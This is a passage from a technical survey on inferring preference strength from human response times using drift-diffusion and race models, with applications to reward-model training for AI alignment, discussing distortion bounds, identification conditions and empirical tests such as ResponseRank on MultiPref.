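Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much utility a method can lose. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any option offers, divided by the average utility of what the method selects, in the worst possible population and with unlimited data. A method with a distortion of 2 may deliver only half of the highest average utility, while one with a distortion of 1 loses nothing with unlimited data.

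If each person makes one comparison and utilities lie between 0 and 1, no method based on choices can guarantee a distortion below b/tanh(b) in DDM notation. This bound is 1.31 for b = 1 and 2.07 for b = 2.

The proof constructs a population whose choices give nothing away. A small share p of people value option A at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value A at 0 and everything else at a tiny amount ε. Choose p so that A ties with each of the other options:

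p·tanh(b) = (1 − p)·tanh(bε) ≈ (1 − p)·bε.

People now split 50 to 50 on every pair of options, so the analyst can only guess which option is A. The average utility of A is p, while that of every other option is (1 − p)·ε, or about p·tanh(b)/b. Dividing the first by the second gives the bound. The analyst could identify A from response times. With b = 1, the minority takes 0.76 seconds on average to compare A with another option, and the nearly indifferent majority takes 1 second.

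To use response times with many options, Echenique and colleagues assume that each person's utility is linear in known features, with weights that differ between people. They score each trial as z·w(t) and regress the scores on the feature differences by ordinary least squares. The estimates converge to the population's average weights. With the quadratic loss, they would converge to weights in which slow responders have more influence. The average utility of the option that ranks best under the least-squares estimates then approaches the highest average utility of any option, so the distortion is 1.

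This result requires that every person follows the basic DDM with the same boundary, and that the features each person sees are unrelated to their preferences. The features must also vary enough to identify the weights. The distortion is a limit for each population separately as the data grow, so it doesn't give a sample size that is large enough for all populations. For any sample size, a population with a smaller, more intense minority can need more data.

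### Simulations and a test on human choices

Echenique and colleagues first simulated people choosing between two options, with a boundary of 1.25 and an average drift of 0.25. They compared the weighted average with a choice-only estimate that used the true boundary. As the sample grew, the weighted average's error kept shrinking, while the choice-only estimate's error stopped falling. The weighted average performed only moderately worse with the two-scale boundary estimate than with the true boundary. A second set of simulations, with four features and up to ten million responses, showed the same pattern.

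The choice-only error is modest in these simulations. When drifts are uniform between −0.25 and 0.75, the choice-only estimate settles at 0.22 instead of 0.25. The weighted average is noisier, so even with a known boundary it takes roughly 2,000 responses to become more accurate than the choice-only estimate. Its advantage is larger when a minority has much stronger preferences than everyone else, as in the 80/20 example.

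The next analysis used choices between money today and ten dollars later, which Echenique, Fallah and Jordan had analysed before. After exclusions, the data contained 13,793 trials from 98 people. The analysis pooled the trials, drew random subsamples without regard to who made each choice, and estimated average weights for money and delay. It compared only the direction of the two weights, since choices alone cannot determine their scale, and it used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide. With subsamples of 5,000 trials, the estimate that used response times reached about 0.998, an error of about 3.6 degrees. Logistic regression levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, an error of about 6.5 degrees.

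This evidence is weaker than it looks. Nobody knows these people's true average weights, so Echenique and colleagues built the target by fitting a choice-only model to each person and averaging the results. Under the DDM, each fit estimates a person's weights multiplied by their boundary, so more cautious people have more influence on the target. The comparison shows that response times from anonymous, pooled data can partly replace knowledge of who made which choice, but it can't show that they correct errors in the choice-only model.

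The analysis also used the recorded times without subtracting non-decision time. If non-decision time was about 0.3 seconds, it alone would have added about 3.2 to the boundary estimate at 5,000 responses. With a boundary this large, the weight is close to b/t for most responses. The improvement may therefore come just from giving quick choices more influence, and other weights that decrease with time might work equally well.

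### When people differ in caution

All these results assume that everyone has the same boundary, but studies of the DDM suggest that boundaries differ between people. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters*, a meta-analysis, found that older adults' boundaries were on average 0.73 standard deviations wider than young adults'. Most studies in *Integrating computational modeling, neuroimaging, and neuromodulation to decompose perceptual decision-making*, a review of research on ageing, also found wider boundaries in older adults, although one found that practice brought their boundaries close to those of younger people. Caution also seems to be partly a personal trait. *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty*, a study of attention tasks, found in nearly all its datasets that people who were cautious in one task tended to be cautious in others.

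Echenique and colleagues prove that when boundaries differ between people, their one-scale boundary estimate converges to the lowest boundary in the population. The least cautious people produce almost all the very fast responses, so they determine the estimate. Echenique and colleagues add that the error will be small if all the boundaries are close together.

When people do not all have the same b, the method almost ignores cautious people, who have a higher b. Suppose half the population has b = 1 and a drift of −0.5, and the other half has b = 2 and a drift of +1. The average drift is +0.25. If the analyst uses b = 1 for everyone, the first half contributes its true drift, but the second half counts as if its drift were only about 0.14, because most of its responses take more than a second and get a weight near zero. The estimated average is −0.18, so the analyst again picks the wrong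 option.

If caution differs between known groups, such as users of two annotation interfaces, the analyst can estimate a separate boundary for each group. To account for differences between individuals within a group, the analyst needs other information about each person. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) suggests timing a simple baseline question, such as one about demographics, and dividing each person's response time by their baseline time. It studies a general model in which stronger preferences produce faster responses. *Happy Times* (Liu and Netzer, 2023) earlier used response times in a similar way to compare happiness from survey answers.

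Under the DDM, dividing response times by each person's baseline time changes what the analyst estimates. If the baseline time is proportional to b², the rescaled responses follow a DDM with the same boundary for everyone and a drift of b·V. The average in the example is then +0.75 instead of +0.25, because the preferences of the cautious half now get twice the weight. Benkert and colleagues show more generally that determining the sign of an average preference requires knowing, up to a constant factor, how response time depends on strength of preference. In the DDM, the analyst knows this if everyone shares the same boundary.

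The shared boundary is also the common unit for comparing people. The data do not determine each person's unit of evidence, so they cannot show whether one person cares twice as much as another who responds identically. Setting the noise to 1 and the boundary to b for everyone assumes that these two people care equally. The average drift across people is an average of their utilities only if that assumption is right.

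## Race models and inferences that need no diffusion model

The quadratic loss uses the DDM only for the predicted ratio, v/b, so an analyst can substitute the formula from another decision model. But in other models, the ratio may not be proportional to the strength of the preference. The analyst then has to know which model is right or draw only conclusions that hold in all of them.

### Races between options

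In a race model, each option has its own running total of evidence, and the person chooses the option whose total reaches a threshold first. Both totals can rise quickly or both can rise slowly, whereas in the DDM evidence for one option is always evidence against the other. Race models can also handle more than two options, such as a choice among five snacks.

The linear ballistic accumulator, which Scott Brown and Andrew Heathcote introduced in 2008, is a race with no noise during the decision. Each option's evidence total rises in a straight line. Its starting height and slope vary from trial to trial, usually with a uniform distribution for the start and a normal one for the slope. In the lognormal race, the totals also rise in straight lines, but the logarithms of their speeds and of their distances to the threshold are normally distributed. The logarithm of each finishing time is then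 also normal, which leads to simple formulas.

In *A General Framework*, Echenique and colleagues derive these formulas for two options, x and y. Option x starts a distance D_x from the threshold and moves at speed V_x, so it finishes after D_x/V_x seconds. The same holds for y, and the decision time is the shorter of the two finishing times. The log distances are independent, with mean D₀ and variance 1. The log speeds have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the mean log speed of each option is its value. Write d for the value of x minus the value of y, m for the average of the two values, and σ for √(4 − 2ρ). Then

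E[z] = 2Φ(d/σ) − 1
E[T] = exp(D₀ + 1 − m)·J(d),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and

J(d) = exp(d/2)·Φ(−d/σ − σ/2) + exp(−d/2)·Φ(d/σ − σ/2).

The mean choice depends only on the difference d, but the mean time also depends on the average m. The ratio is therefore

E[z]/E[T] = exp(m − D₀ − 1)·(2Φ(d/σ) − 1)/J(d).

Adding 1 to both values leaves the choice probabilities unchanged but makes decisions 2.7 times as fast on average, so the ratio becomes 2.7 times as large. The table shows four pairs with D₀ = 1 and ρ = 0.

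| Values of x and y | Difference | Share choosing x | Mean time (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 69% | 1.33 | 0.29 |
| 2 and 1 | 1 | 69% | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| 3 and 2 | 1 | 69% | 0.18 | 2.12 |
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 84% | 0.67 | 1.02 |

The preference for 3 over 2 is half as strong as the preference for 2 over 0, but an analyst who interpreted these ratios with the DDM would conclude that it is twice as strong. Each ratio still has the right sign because the mean choice does.

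The table also suggests that mean response times can help tell the models apart. If two pairs have the same choice share, they have the same mean time in the basic DDM with a common boundary, however valuable the options are, but in the race the more valuable pair has a shorter mean time. The race also produces slow errors without any extra assumption. For the pair worth 1 and 0, choices of x take 1.21 seconds on average and choices of y take 1.60.

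#### Fitting the race

The quadratic loss still has its minimum at the true ratios when the race's formula replaces v/b. The race also identifies some weights that the DDM cannot. A feature that both options in a pair share, such as a common price, cancels out in the DDM but changes the decision speed in the race, so its weight affects the ratio if the price varies between pairs. A constant added to every option's value still can't be separated from D₀.

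The minimum is harder to find, however, because the predicted ratio contains exp(m), which makes the loss non-convex. If x is the better option and the analyst knows d and varies only m, the expected loss is concave wherever the predicted ratio is less than half the true one. For the pair worth 2 and 1, with a true m of 1.5, this happens at any guess below about 0.8. The slope approaches zero as the guess falls further, so gradient descent hardly moves from a starting point that is far too low. With several weights, there may also be more than one local minimum. Echenique and colleagues solve the problem numerically for the money experiment, where the race predicts choices less accurately than the DDM.

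### Where the person looks

Overall value can affect the ratio in a diffusion model too, if the drift depends on attention. In 2010 Ian Krajbich, Carrie Armel and Antonio Rangel proposed a version of the DDM in which the drift changes whenever the person looks from one option to the other. While the person looks at x, the drift is u(x) − θ·u(y), and while they look at y, it is θ·u(x) − u(y). The factor θ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of the option the person is not looking at. If θ = 1, gaze has no effect and the model is the basic DDM.

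The stopped-evidence argument shows what the ratio measures here. Let T_x and T_y be the time the person spends looking at each option during a decision, so that T = T_x + T_y. The evidence at the moment of choice is still bz, and the noise still averages zero, provided that the person's gaze does not anticipate future noise. Taking averages gives

b·E[z] = (u(x) − θ·u(y))·E[T_x] + (θ·u(x) − u(y))·E[T_y].

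Dividing by b·E[T] shows that the ratio is the average drift over looking time, divided by b. If q is the share of looking time that goes to x, this average drift equals

½(1 + θ)·(u(x) − u(y)) + (q − ½)·(1 − θ)·(u(x) + u(y)).

When the person looks at both options equally, the second term disappears and the ratio is proportional to the difference in utility. The factor ½(1 + θ) is the same for every pair, so, like an unknown boundary, it only changes the scale of the inferred utility differences.

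Unequal looking makes the ratio depend on the sum of the utilities. Suppose θ = 0.3, b = 1, and the person spends 60% of the time looking at x. If both options are worth 2, the ratio is 0.28 instead of zero. If both are worth 5, it is 0.70, which is what equal looking would give if x were worth about 1.1 more than y. Counterbalancing sides largely removes the effect of a habit of looking left, but it does not help if one snack draws more looks because its package is more colourful. An analyst with an eye tracker can use the equation for b·E[z], because it holds for every pair and the recordings provide T_x and T_y. Enough different pairs then determine θ and the scaled utilities.

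### Models that can fit anything

The ratio means different things in different models, so an analyst would want to use the data to choose between them. Jones and Dzhafarov (2014), in *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time*, proved that this is impossible if the models are flexible enough. They showed that the diffusion model and the linear ballistic accumulator can each match every possible pattern of choices and response times exactly if the rate at which evidence grows can follow any distribution across trials.

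If we remove the noise within trials from the diffusion model, evidence rises or falls in a straight line at some rate V and reaches a boundary after b/|V| seconds. Setting V = bz/t then reproduces a trial with choice z and time t, and the distribution of these rates over all trials reproduces the data perfectly. The same method works for the race model if the chosen option has the speed that makes it finish at time t and the other option is slower.

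Two models that fit equally well can therefore imply different preference strengths. In the running example, where b = 1.5 and v = 0.8, the noisy model has a drift of 0.8 on every trial. The noiseless model fits the same data with an average drift of b·E[z/T] = 1.31. More trials would not distinguish the models, because they make identical predictions for this pair. The models differ in their assumption about how drifts vary, which researchers often treat as a technical detail.

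Philip Smith, Roger Ratcliff and Gail McKoon replied that a model with little or no noise during the decision is hardly a diffusion model. In the standard DDM, noise within trials causes most of the variation in response times, and the variation between trials has a restricted form. In *The Falsifiability of Actual Decision-Making Models*, Heathcote, Wagenmakers and Brown (2014) argued that a model with infinitely flexible distributions would obviously fit anything, and that this was why nobody had proposed one in over half a century.

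Both replies defend the models that psychologists fit, and neither refutes the theorem. The theorem matters more for a crowd's preferences, where an analyst has little reason to expect drifts to be normally distributed. The weight w(t) from the previous section works for any distribution of drifts, but only because the method fixes the size of the noise and gives everyone the same boundary. If the noise could be zero, the same data would be compatible with a different average drift.

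In practice, the choice between standard models may matter less. In *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, seventeen teams analysed the same 14 datasets, each with two conditions, without knowing what the experimenters had changed between the conditions. The teams used various models and mostly reached similar conclusions, although their modelling choices had some effect. Many simple methods were as accurate as complex ones. However, detecting that a task became easier is less demanding than measuring how many times stronger one preference is than another.

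### Finding the preferred option without a noise distribution

An analyst who only wants to know which option a person prefers can assume much less. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2021) starts from a random utility model. On each trial, the difference in utility between options x and y takes a random value δ with mean u(x) − u(y). The person chooses x if δ is positive and y if it is negative. The response time is r(|δ|), where r, called the chronometric function, is decreasing, so larger differences produce faster choices. The analyst does not need to know the shape of r or the distribution of δ.

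Under such weak assumptions, we can't infer from choices alone which option has the higher average utility, because a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give the example of a person choosing between one unit of money for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of 20 units. The person's attitude to risk varies uniformly over a range. They take the certain payment 60% of the time, but the lottery's average utility is higher by about 0.05 because they prefer it strongly when they do prefer it.

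Response times can rule out this kind of asymmetry. Let p be the share of trials on which the person chooses x. Let F_x(t) be the share of the x choices that take at most t seconds, and define F_y(t) in the same way for y. If

F_y(t) ≤ (p/(1 − p))·F_x(t) for every t,

then u(x) ≥ u(y). If the inequality is also strict at some t, then u(x) > u(y). Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives a simpler version: within every time limit, the person must choose x at least as often as y.

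In the proof, a choice of x within t seconds means that δ is at least some size a, and a choice of y within t seconds means that δ is at most −a. The condition implies that P(δ ≥ a) is at least P(δ ≤ −a) for every positive a. The mean of δ is the integral of P(δ ≥ a) − P(δ ≤ −a) over all positive a, so it cannot be negative.

The table gives two small datasets of 100 choices each. For simplicity, every response takes either one or two seconds.

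| Dataset | x in 1 second | x in 2 seconds | y in 1 second | y in 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 25 | 15 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 30 | 10 |

The person chooses x 60 times in both datasets. In dataset A, x leads by 30 to 25 after one second and by 60 to 40 after two, so the condition holds even though the y choices are faster on average. In dataset B, y leads by 30 to 20 after one second, so the condition fails. Suppose a two-second response means a utility difference of 1. The average of δ in dataset B is then +0.1 if a one-second response means a difference of 2, but −0.1 if it means 4, so the data are consistent with a preference for either option.

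#### When the condition holds

The condition gives the right answer in many models. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that it holds for data from a DDM with a constant or falling boundary, and for data from any random utility model with symmetric noise and a chronometric function. It also holds in a DDM with a random starting point distributed symmetrically around zero, even when errors are faster than correct choices. This is because, when v > 0, every path to +b from a start ζ is more likely than its mirror image, a path to −b from −ζ that takes the same time.

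The same result holds in the lognormal race. Suppose x is the better option, and swap the random parts of the two finishing times. This leaves all probabilities unchanged because both parts have the same distribution. Every trial that y would have won within t seconds becomes one that x wins within t seconds, so x wins within t seconds at least as often as y. An analyst can therefore identify the preferred option without having to choose between the DDM and the race.

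Non-decision time also does not affect the condition. A constant delay shifts both response-time distributions by the same amount, so x keeps its lead within every time limit. The condition still holds when response times vary randomly, as long as the variation is unrelated to the utilities and the choice.

Because of this generality, the analyst learns the order of the options but not the size of the difference. Multiplying every δ by ten and adjusting r to match would leave the choices and response times unchanged. The condition can also be inconclusive. In the previous section's example, where a minority strongly prefers the first option, that option leads among the fastest choices, but the second leads overall. The condition therefore reveals no preference, while the choice-to-time ratio gives the wrong one. According to Benkert and colleagues, the condition reveals a preference for slightly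 more than 60% of the inconsistent choices in data collected by John Clithero.

### Predicting pairs that the person has not seen

By further assuming that δ is symmetric around its mean, an analyst can also use response times to rank two options the person never compared. Suppose a person chooses snack A over a reference snack 80% of the time and snack B over the same reference 60% of the time. These shares alone do not show whether the person prefers A to B, because the noise may differ between the pairs.

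Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, compare snacks by the time at which half of all trials have ended in a choice of the snack over the reference. If the distribution of the utility difference δ is symmetric, δ is above its mean on half the trials, and these trials produce the fastest choices of the snack. The time that separates them from the slower choices is therefore the response time when δ equals its mean. A is chosen on 80% of trials, so this time is the 62.5th percentile of the response times for A choices (50/80). B is chosen on 60%, so it is the 83rd percentile for B choices (50/60). If these times are 1.2 seconds for A and 1.9 seconds for B, the person prefers A. Comparing mean or median response times could give the wrong order.

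Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani tested this method on two datasets in which people made the same choices between gambles several times. It predicted 76% and 72% of new choices correctly. The standard methods, which assume a formula for utility and a distribution for the noise, predicted at most 60% and 59%. The new method both uses response times and drops the assumed formula for utility, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed to the gain. The advantage disappeared when they added the assumption that the noise has the same distribution for every pair of gambles and predicted choice frequencies.

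### How much the analyst must know about response times

Benkert and colleagues generalise these results in the 2026 version of *Time is Knowledge*. If the analyst knew the chronometric function exactly, they could recover the whole distribution of δ from the choices and response times. If they know only that the function belongs to some class, they can still recover any property of the distribution that stays the same under every transformation linking the functions in that class. For example, testing which option is preferred requires the same function for both options. Testing whether one group has systematically higher values of δ than another requires the same function for both groups, but the function can differ between the two options.

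They also relax the assumption that both options have the same chronometric function. Suppose option y is preselected, so that choosing it takes 0.3 seconds less than choosing x for the same strength of preference. The analyst compares choices of y within 1.7 seconds with choices of x within 2 seconds, and keeps the same 0.3-second gap for every other time limit. If the size of this gap is unknown, the analyst can repeat the test for all plausible values and accept the result only if it holds for each.

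A default can also change the choices themselves, and Benkert and colleagues show how to recover people's true preferences by observing the same population under two opposite defaults. They assume that each default shifts a truly indifferent person by the same amount, in opposite directions. People who truly prefer x then choose it within some cutoff time when x is the default, and people who truly prefer y choose it within the same cutoff when y is the default. Everyone belongs to one of these groups, so the right cutoff is the one at which the two shares add up to 100%. If 45% choose x within three seconds when x is the default, and 55% choose y within three seconds when y is the default, then 45% truly prefer x. Benkert and colleagues checked such predictions against an experiment that also had a version without a default, and found them very accurate.

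Other recent work also avoids the DDM. *Who Likes It More* (2025) uses response times in surveys to find which option a group prefers and to rank populations by the strength of that preference. *ResponseRank* requires only that responses tend to be faster when preferences are stronger, and that the analyst can roughly rank the comparisons by strength. The ranking helps train a reward model, which recovers the sizes of utility differences because its utility scores must also fit the choices.

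*Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) instead assumes a specific distribution of response times (exponential, gamma or Poisson) whose parameters depend on the difference in value. Unlike the test for the preferred option, this method estimates the strength of each preference. But these estimates depend on the assumed formula, just as estimates from the choice-to-time ratio depend on the DDM.

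## Evidence from human choices and from reward-model training

Most tests of response-time methods use at least some simulated data. A few studies recorded people's real choices and response times. Others used real options but generated the choices and times from the DDM. In bandit simulations, researchers combine the two approaches by fitting a DDM to each person's recorded answers and then simulating new answers from it.

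Testing whether people behave enough like the DDM for these methods to help requires recorded human choices and response times. In simulations where the DDM generates the answers, a DDM-based method starts with the right model, so the test measures only how efficiently the method uses data.

### Money now or later

In *A General Framework*, Echenique and colleagues tested the quadratic loss on the money experiment. They fitted three models to each person's first 100 choices and predicted the remaining 40 or so.

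| Model | Wrong predictions | Errors per 40 choices |
|---|---|---|
| DDM with choices and times | 6.3% | 2.5 |
| DDM with choices only | 7.5% | 3.0 |
| Lognormal race | 12.2% | 4.9 |

Using response times prevented about one wrong prediction for every two people. The gain is small, and the paper gives no standard error for it, but the distribution of error rates across people was lower with response times at almost every point. The race model did worse than even the choice-only DDM. Echenique and colleagues had set two of its parameters, D₀ and ρ, to zero, but found that other settings did not help much.

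In this experiment, the DDM's predicted choice depends only on the estimated price of waiting. The model predicts that a person takes m dollars today if the price per day, multiplied by the number of days, exceeds the 10 − m dollars they would give up. The two versions of the DDM therefore make different predictions only because they estimate different prices.

Echenique and colleagues convert the price into a daily discount factor, exp(−price), with the price in dollars, so a price of eight cents gives a factor of 0.923. A higher factor means a more patient person, although one sentence in the paper states the reverse. Including response times raised the estimated factor for almost 90% of people. Because the model with response times also predicts better, Echenique and colleagues conclude that standard choice-only methods slightly underestimate discount factors.

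The better predictions support this conclusion, but the shift is so consistent that some assumption is probably wrong for most people. If everyone followed the DDM with linear utility, both methods would be estimating the same quantity, and random errors would make the factor higher with response times for about half the people, rather than nine in ten. People may, for example, be more cautious about some pairs than others. In an earlier example, extra caution about delays made someone seem more patient than they were when the estimate used response times, and less patient when it used only choices.

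#### Were the response times predicted well?

Echenique and colleagues also predicted the response times in the test data. They chose each person's boundary to match that person's average time, then took the interval within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. On average, 5.1% of the recorded times fell outside this interval, and they present this as accurate prediction.

A share of 5.1% outside the interval is too low. In a correct DDM, about 17% of decision times fall outside it when the drift is zero, and the share rises as preferences get stronger, to about 21% at bv = 2. The predicted spread is therefore too wide. At zero drift, the interval runs from 18% to 182% of the mean, so recorded times easily fall inside it.

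Non-decision time may explain the excess. Suppose a person is indifferent, has b = 1, and spends one second reading and pressing the key. Their response times have a mean of 2 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.82 seconds. A DDM without non-decision time needs b² = 2 to match this mean, and it then predicts a standard deviation of 1.63 seconds. In that case, 4.9% of the response times would fall outside the interval, close to the observed 5.1%. Other departures from the DDM could also make response times less variable than predicted.

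### Snacks, advertisements and food gambles

The test on the money experiment used the same kind of choice for fitting and prediction. In 2018 the economist John Clithero published a harder test, and *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* describes its design. First, 31 people compared each of 17 snacks with a fixed reference snack and answered yes or no, ten times per snack. They then chose between pairs of snacks, seeing each pair once. Clithero fitted a DDM to the yes-or-no answers, without assuming linear utility, and tested it on the choices between pairs. *ResponseRank* cites the study as evidence that response times can improve a model's predictions in new cases.

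Sawarni and colleagues cite Arkady Konovalov and Ian Krajbich's 2019 article, *Revealed strength of preference*, for the link between response speed and strength of preference.

Outside the laboratory, Khai Xiang Chiong and colleagues (2024) applied a DDM to data from an online advertising company, whose users saw an advertisement before making a decision. According to Echenique and colleagues, the DDM estimates differed systematically from those of a logit model. This difference alone does not show which estimates are better.

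#### Predicting the choices of new people

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) ran a more recent test on recorded response times in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to read a few of a new person's choices and predict the next one without retraining. The data came from a 2018 experiment by Stephanie Smith and Ian Krajbich, in which 42 people chose between gambles that each paid out one of two foods at random. Each person had already rated the foods, and the ratings served as features.

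Sun and colleagues set aside a small group of participants, treated them as a new type of person, and trained the network on the rest. The table shows how often the network predicted the excluded group's choices correctly.

| Example choices given | Choices only | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The gain grows with the number of examples and is larger than in the money experiment. With 16 examples, response times also raised accuracy from 67.5% to 71.0% for the kinds of people the network had trained on. These results come from one dataset of 42 people, so they are weak evidence of how large the gain would be elsewhere.

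In simulations with DDM data, adding response times raised the same network's accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5% for a type of person outside the training distribution, but lowered it from 92.5% to 90.5% for people from within it.

Sun and colleagues also claim that a network cannot adapt to new people from choices alone, even with unlimited data and an expressive architecture, but their theorem covers only a simplified transformer. This transformer averages z·x over the examples, where z is the choice (±1) and x is the difference in features, and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix. With a boundary of ½, as in the paper, the average approaches the mean of x·tanh(x·w/2), where w is the person's vector of preference weights. They show that no single matrix can turn this mean back into w for every person.

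For example, if the only feature always equals 1, the mean is 0.46 for a person with w = 1 and 0.96 for a person with w = 4. Multiplying by 2.16 gives the right weight for the first person but only 2.1 for the second.

But the mean still determines the weights. Take two possible sets of weights, w and w̃, and let d be the difference between the means they produce. Then

(w − w̃)·d = the average of (x·w − x·w̃)·(tanh(x·w/2) − tanh(x·w̃/2)).

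Because tanh is increasing, the two factors on the right always have the same sign. The average is therefore positive unless w and w̃ imply the same drift for every pair. If the features vary enough, different weights produce different means, and a network that can learn a curved function could recover the weights from unlimited choices. Response times are useful in practice because they reduce the number of choices needed.

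### Finding a favourite food with simulated answers

A recommender system often needs to find only a person's favourite option, and has limited time to do so. The bandit experiments in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* test whether response times help. They use data from three food experiments: the gambles, Clithero's comparisons with a reference snack, and a 2010 experiment in which people chose between two snacks. The researchers fitted a DDM with linear utility to each participant's data.

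| Experiment | People | Recorded choices per person | Average boundary | Range of boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food gambles | 42 | 60–200 | 1.44 | 0.72–2.47 |
| Snack or reference | 31 | 167–170 | 1.10 | 0.76–1.40 |
| Pairs of snacks | 39 | 49–100 | 1.34 | 0.75–2.19 |

Within each experiment, the most cautious person's fitted boundary was between 1.8 and 3.5 times the least cautious person's. Part of this spread is estimation error, but the variation still casts doubt on methods for pooled data that assume everyone has the same boundary.

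The researchers then used the fitted models to simulate the people in the timed search described earlier, in which an algorithm gradually discards the less promising options. They ran the search 300 times for each simulated person and each method, and counted how often the algorithm chose the wrong option.

The paper's plots show that in all three experiments, the algorithm made fewer errors when it estimated preferences from choices and response times than when it used the same rule for selecting questions but only the choices. A third version used only choices and concentrated on pairs that seemed nearly tied. It did worst because these questions took longer to answer, which used up the time, and because the algorithm had to pick them using its own earlier estimates.

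The researchers also tried an estimator that combines the choice-to-time ratio with the log-odds of the choices, as in the formula for the revealed drift, but it did not perform well as consistently as the ratio alone. One likely reason is that when a pair has only a few answers, they are often unanimous. This makes the log-odds infinite, and the researchers had to replace them with the same arbitrary finite value as in EZ-diffusion.

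The human data make these simulations more realistic by supplying plausible boundaries and preferences. At the average boundary for the food gambles and a drift of 1, the Fisher information formulas imply that an answer with its response time provides about as much information as three answers without response times. But every simulated answer follows the DDM exactly, with a constant boundary and drift, so the simulated people never produce slow errors, get distracted or become less cautious over time. The results therefore show that the method would save time for people who fit the DDM, but not how much it would save for the 112 people in the experiments.

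### Real images with simulated judgements

Sawarni and colleagues tested their orthogonal loss on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 images that several image generators produced from written prompts. They treated PickScore, an existing model that scores how good an image is for a prompt, as the true reward. For each pair of images, the difference in PickScore set the drift of a simulated DDM, which produced the choice and the response time. The experiment did not use the human comparisons collected for the dataset.

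They then trained a neural network to recover the reward. Its inputs were lists of 1,024 numbers that CLIP, a model of images and text, produces for the prompt and each image. They compared the orthogonal loss with the uncorrected loss and with the usual loss that uses only choices. The orthogonal loss gave a much lower squared error at every training set size. It also gave lower regret on 10,000 new pairs.

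The experiment shows that the orthogonal loss works with complex inputs and a large network, which the tests on random vectors could not show. The task was still easier than learning human taste. PickScore is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, so the network's inputs probably contained much of the information needed to reproduce the scores. All the simulated judges also shared one reward function, whereas real people disagree about images.

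### Ranking comparisons by speed

*ResponseRank*, published in December 2025, describes a method that avoids most of the DDM's assumptions. It uses only the order of response times within groups of similar comparisons, such as one annotator's judgements on texts of similar length.

Suppose a group contains k comparisons, ordered from the fastest to the slowest. Let s₁ be the utility of the chosen option minus that of the rejected option in the fastest comparison, s₂ the same difference in the next one, and so on. The model assigns this order the probability

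Π exp(s_j) / (exp(s_j) + … + exp(s_k) + 1),

where the product runs over j from 1 to k. This is the Plackett–Luce model, a standard model of rankings, with one extra item that always has strength zero and comes last. That item contributes the 1 in the denominator. It pushes every s_j to be positive, so the fitted utilities also have to agree with the choices. With a single comparison, the formula becomes 1/(1 + exp(−s₁)), the Bradley–Terry model.

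For example, suppose an annotator makes one choice in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3 seconds. If a reward model gives the quick choice a utility difference of 1.7 and the slow choice 0.5, the ranking by response time has a probability of 42%. If the two differences are swapped, the probability falls to 17%. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the choices, so it gives both versions a likelihood of 53%. Training on the ranking therefore leads the reward model to assign the stronger preference to the quick choice.

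#### Results with simulated response times

The method's first test used 50 simulated comparisons per dataset, divided among five groups representing annotators with very different speeds. The table shows how accurately the fitted models predicted new choices, averaged over 100 datasets.

| Source of choices and times | Choices only | Ranked within groups | Ranked in one pool | Shuffled times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
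| DDM | 76.3% | 77.7% | 69.9% | 67.2% |
| Bradley–Terry choices, lognormal times | 76.9% | 80.8% | 71.0% | 67.3% |
| No noise | 77.7% | 82.1% | 73.3% | 69.0% |

Ranking within groups improved the predictions in all three cases, but by only 1.4 percentage points when the data came from the DDM, whose response times are very noisy. It also improved estimates of the relative sizes of utility differences. For the DDM data, the correlation between the true and estimated sizes rose from 0.50 to 0.56.

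Ranking all comparisons by response time across annotators did worse than ignoring the times, because a slow annotator's strong preferences ranked below a fast annotator's weak ones. Shuffling the times did even worse. Uninformative response times can therefore make a reward model worse, even when the method uses only their order.

#### Results with language-model answers

*ResponseRank* also reports a test with real response times from people judging language-model answers. The data came from MultiPref, in which 227 people compared pairs of answers, with four people judging each pair. The researchers trained reward models based on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and repeated the training 30 times with different splits of the data. To rank the comparisons by response time, they grouped them by annotator and by eight ranges of text length, and ranked them in groups of at most two.

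The table shows the models' scores on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests reward models on prompts from outside the training data.

| How the method ranked comparisons | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| No ranking (choices only) | 52.6% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Strength stated by the annotator | 53.2% |
| Agreement between annotators | 55.6% |

Ranking by response time was no better than ranking at random, and both were about five points worse than using choices alone. On held-out MultiPref comparisons, the two rankings were again almost equal, at 72.4% and 72.2%. The choice-only model scored 70.9% on this test, but 74.2% when training stopped after two passes through the data instead of three. Response times therefore added no useful information on either test.

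Agreement between annotators improved the benchmark score by three points, but it requires several people to judge each pair, which response time does not. The choice-only model in this comparison learned from one randomly selected judgement per pair. Training it on all four judgements would have made the comparison fairer.

The way MultiPref measured time may explain the failure. The recorded time covers the whole annotation, including a justification and questions about the strength of the preference and each answer's helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. An annotator might choose an answer in seconds and then spend minutes explaining the choice. The result is therefore strong evidence against using total annotation time to measure preference strength, but much weaker evidence about the time people take to choose.

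### Recording response times from annotators

In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique and colleagues write that standard preference datasets for language models do not yet record response times, and that recording them would require little extra equipment. Although a timestamp is easy to save, isolating the time a person spends deciding is much harder.

#### Reading time

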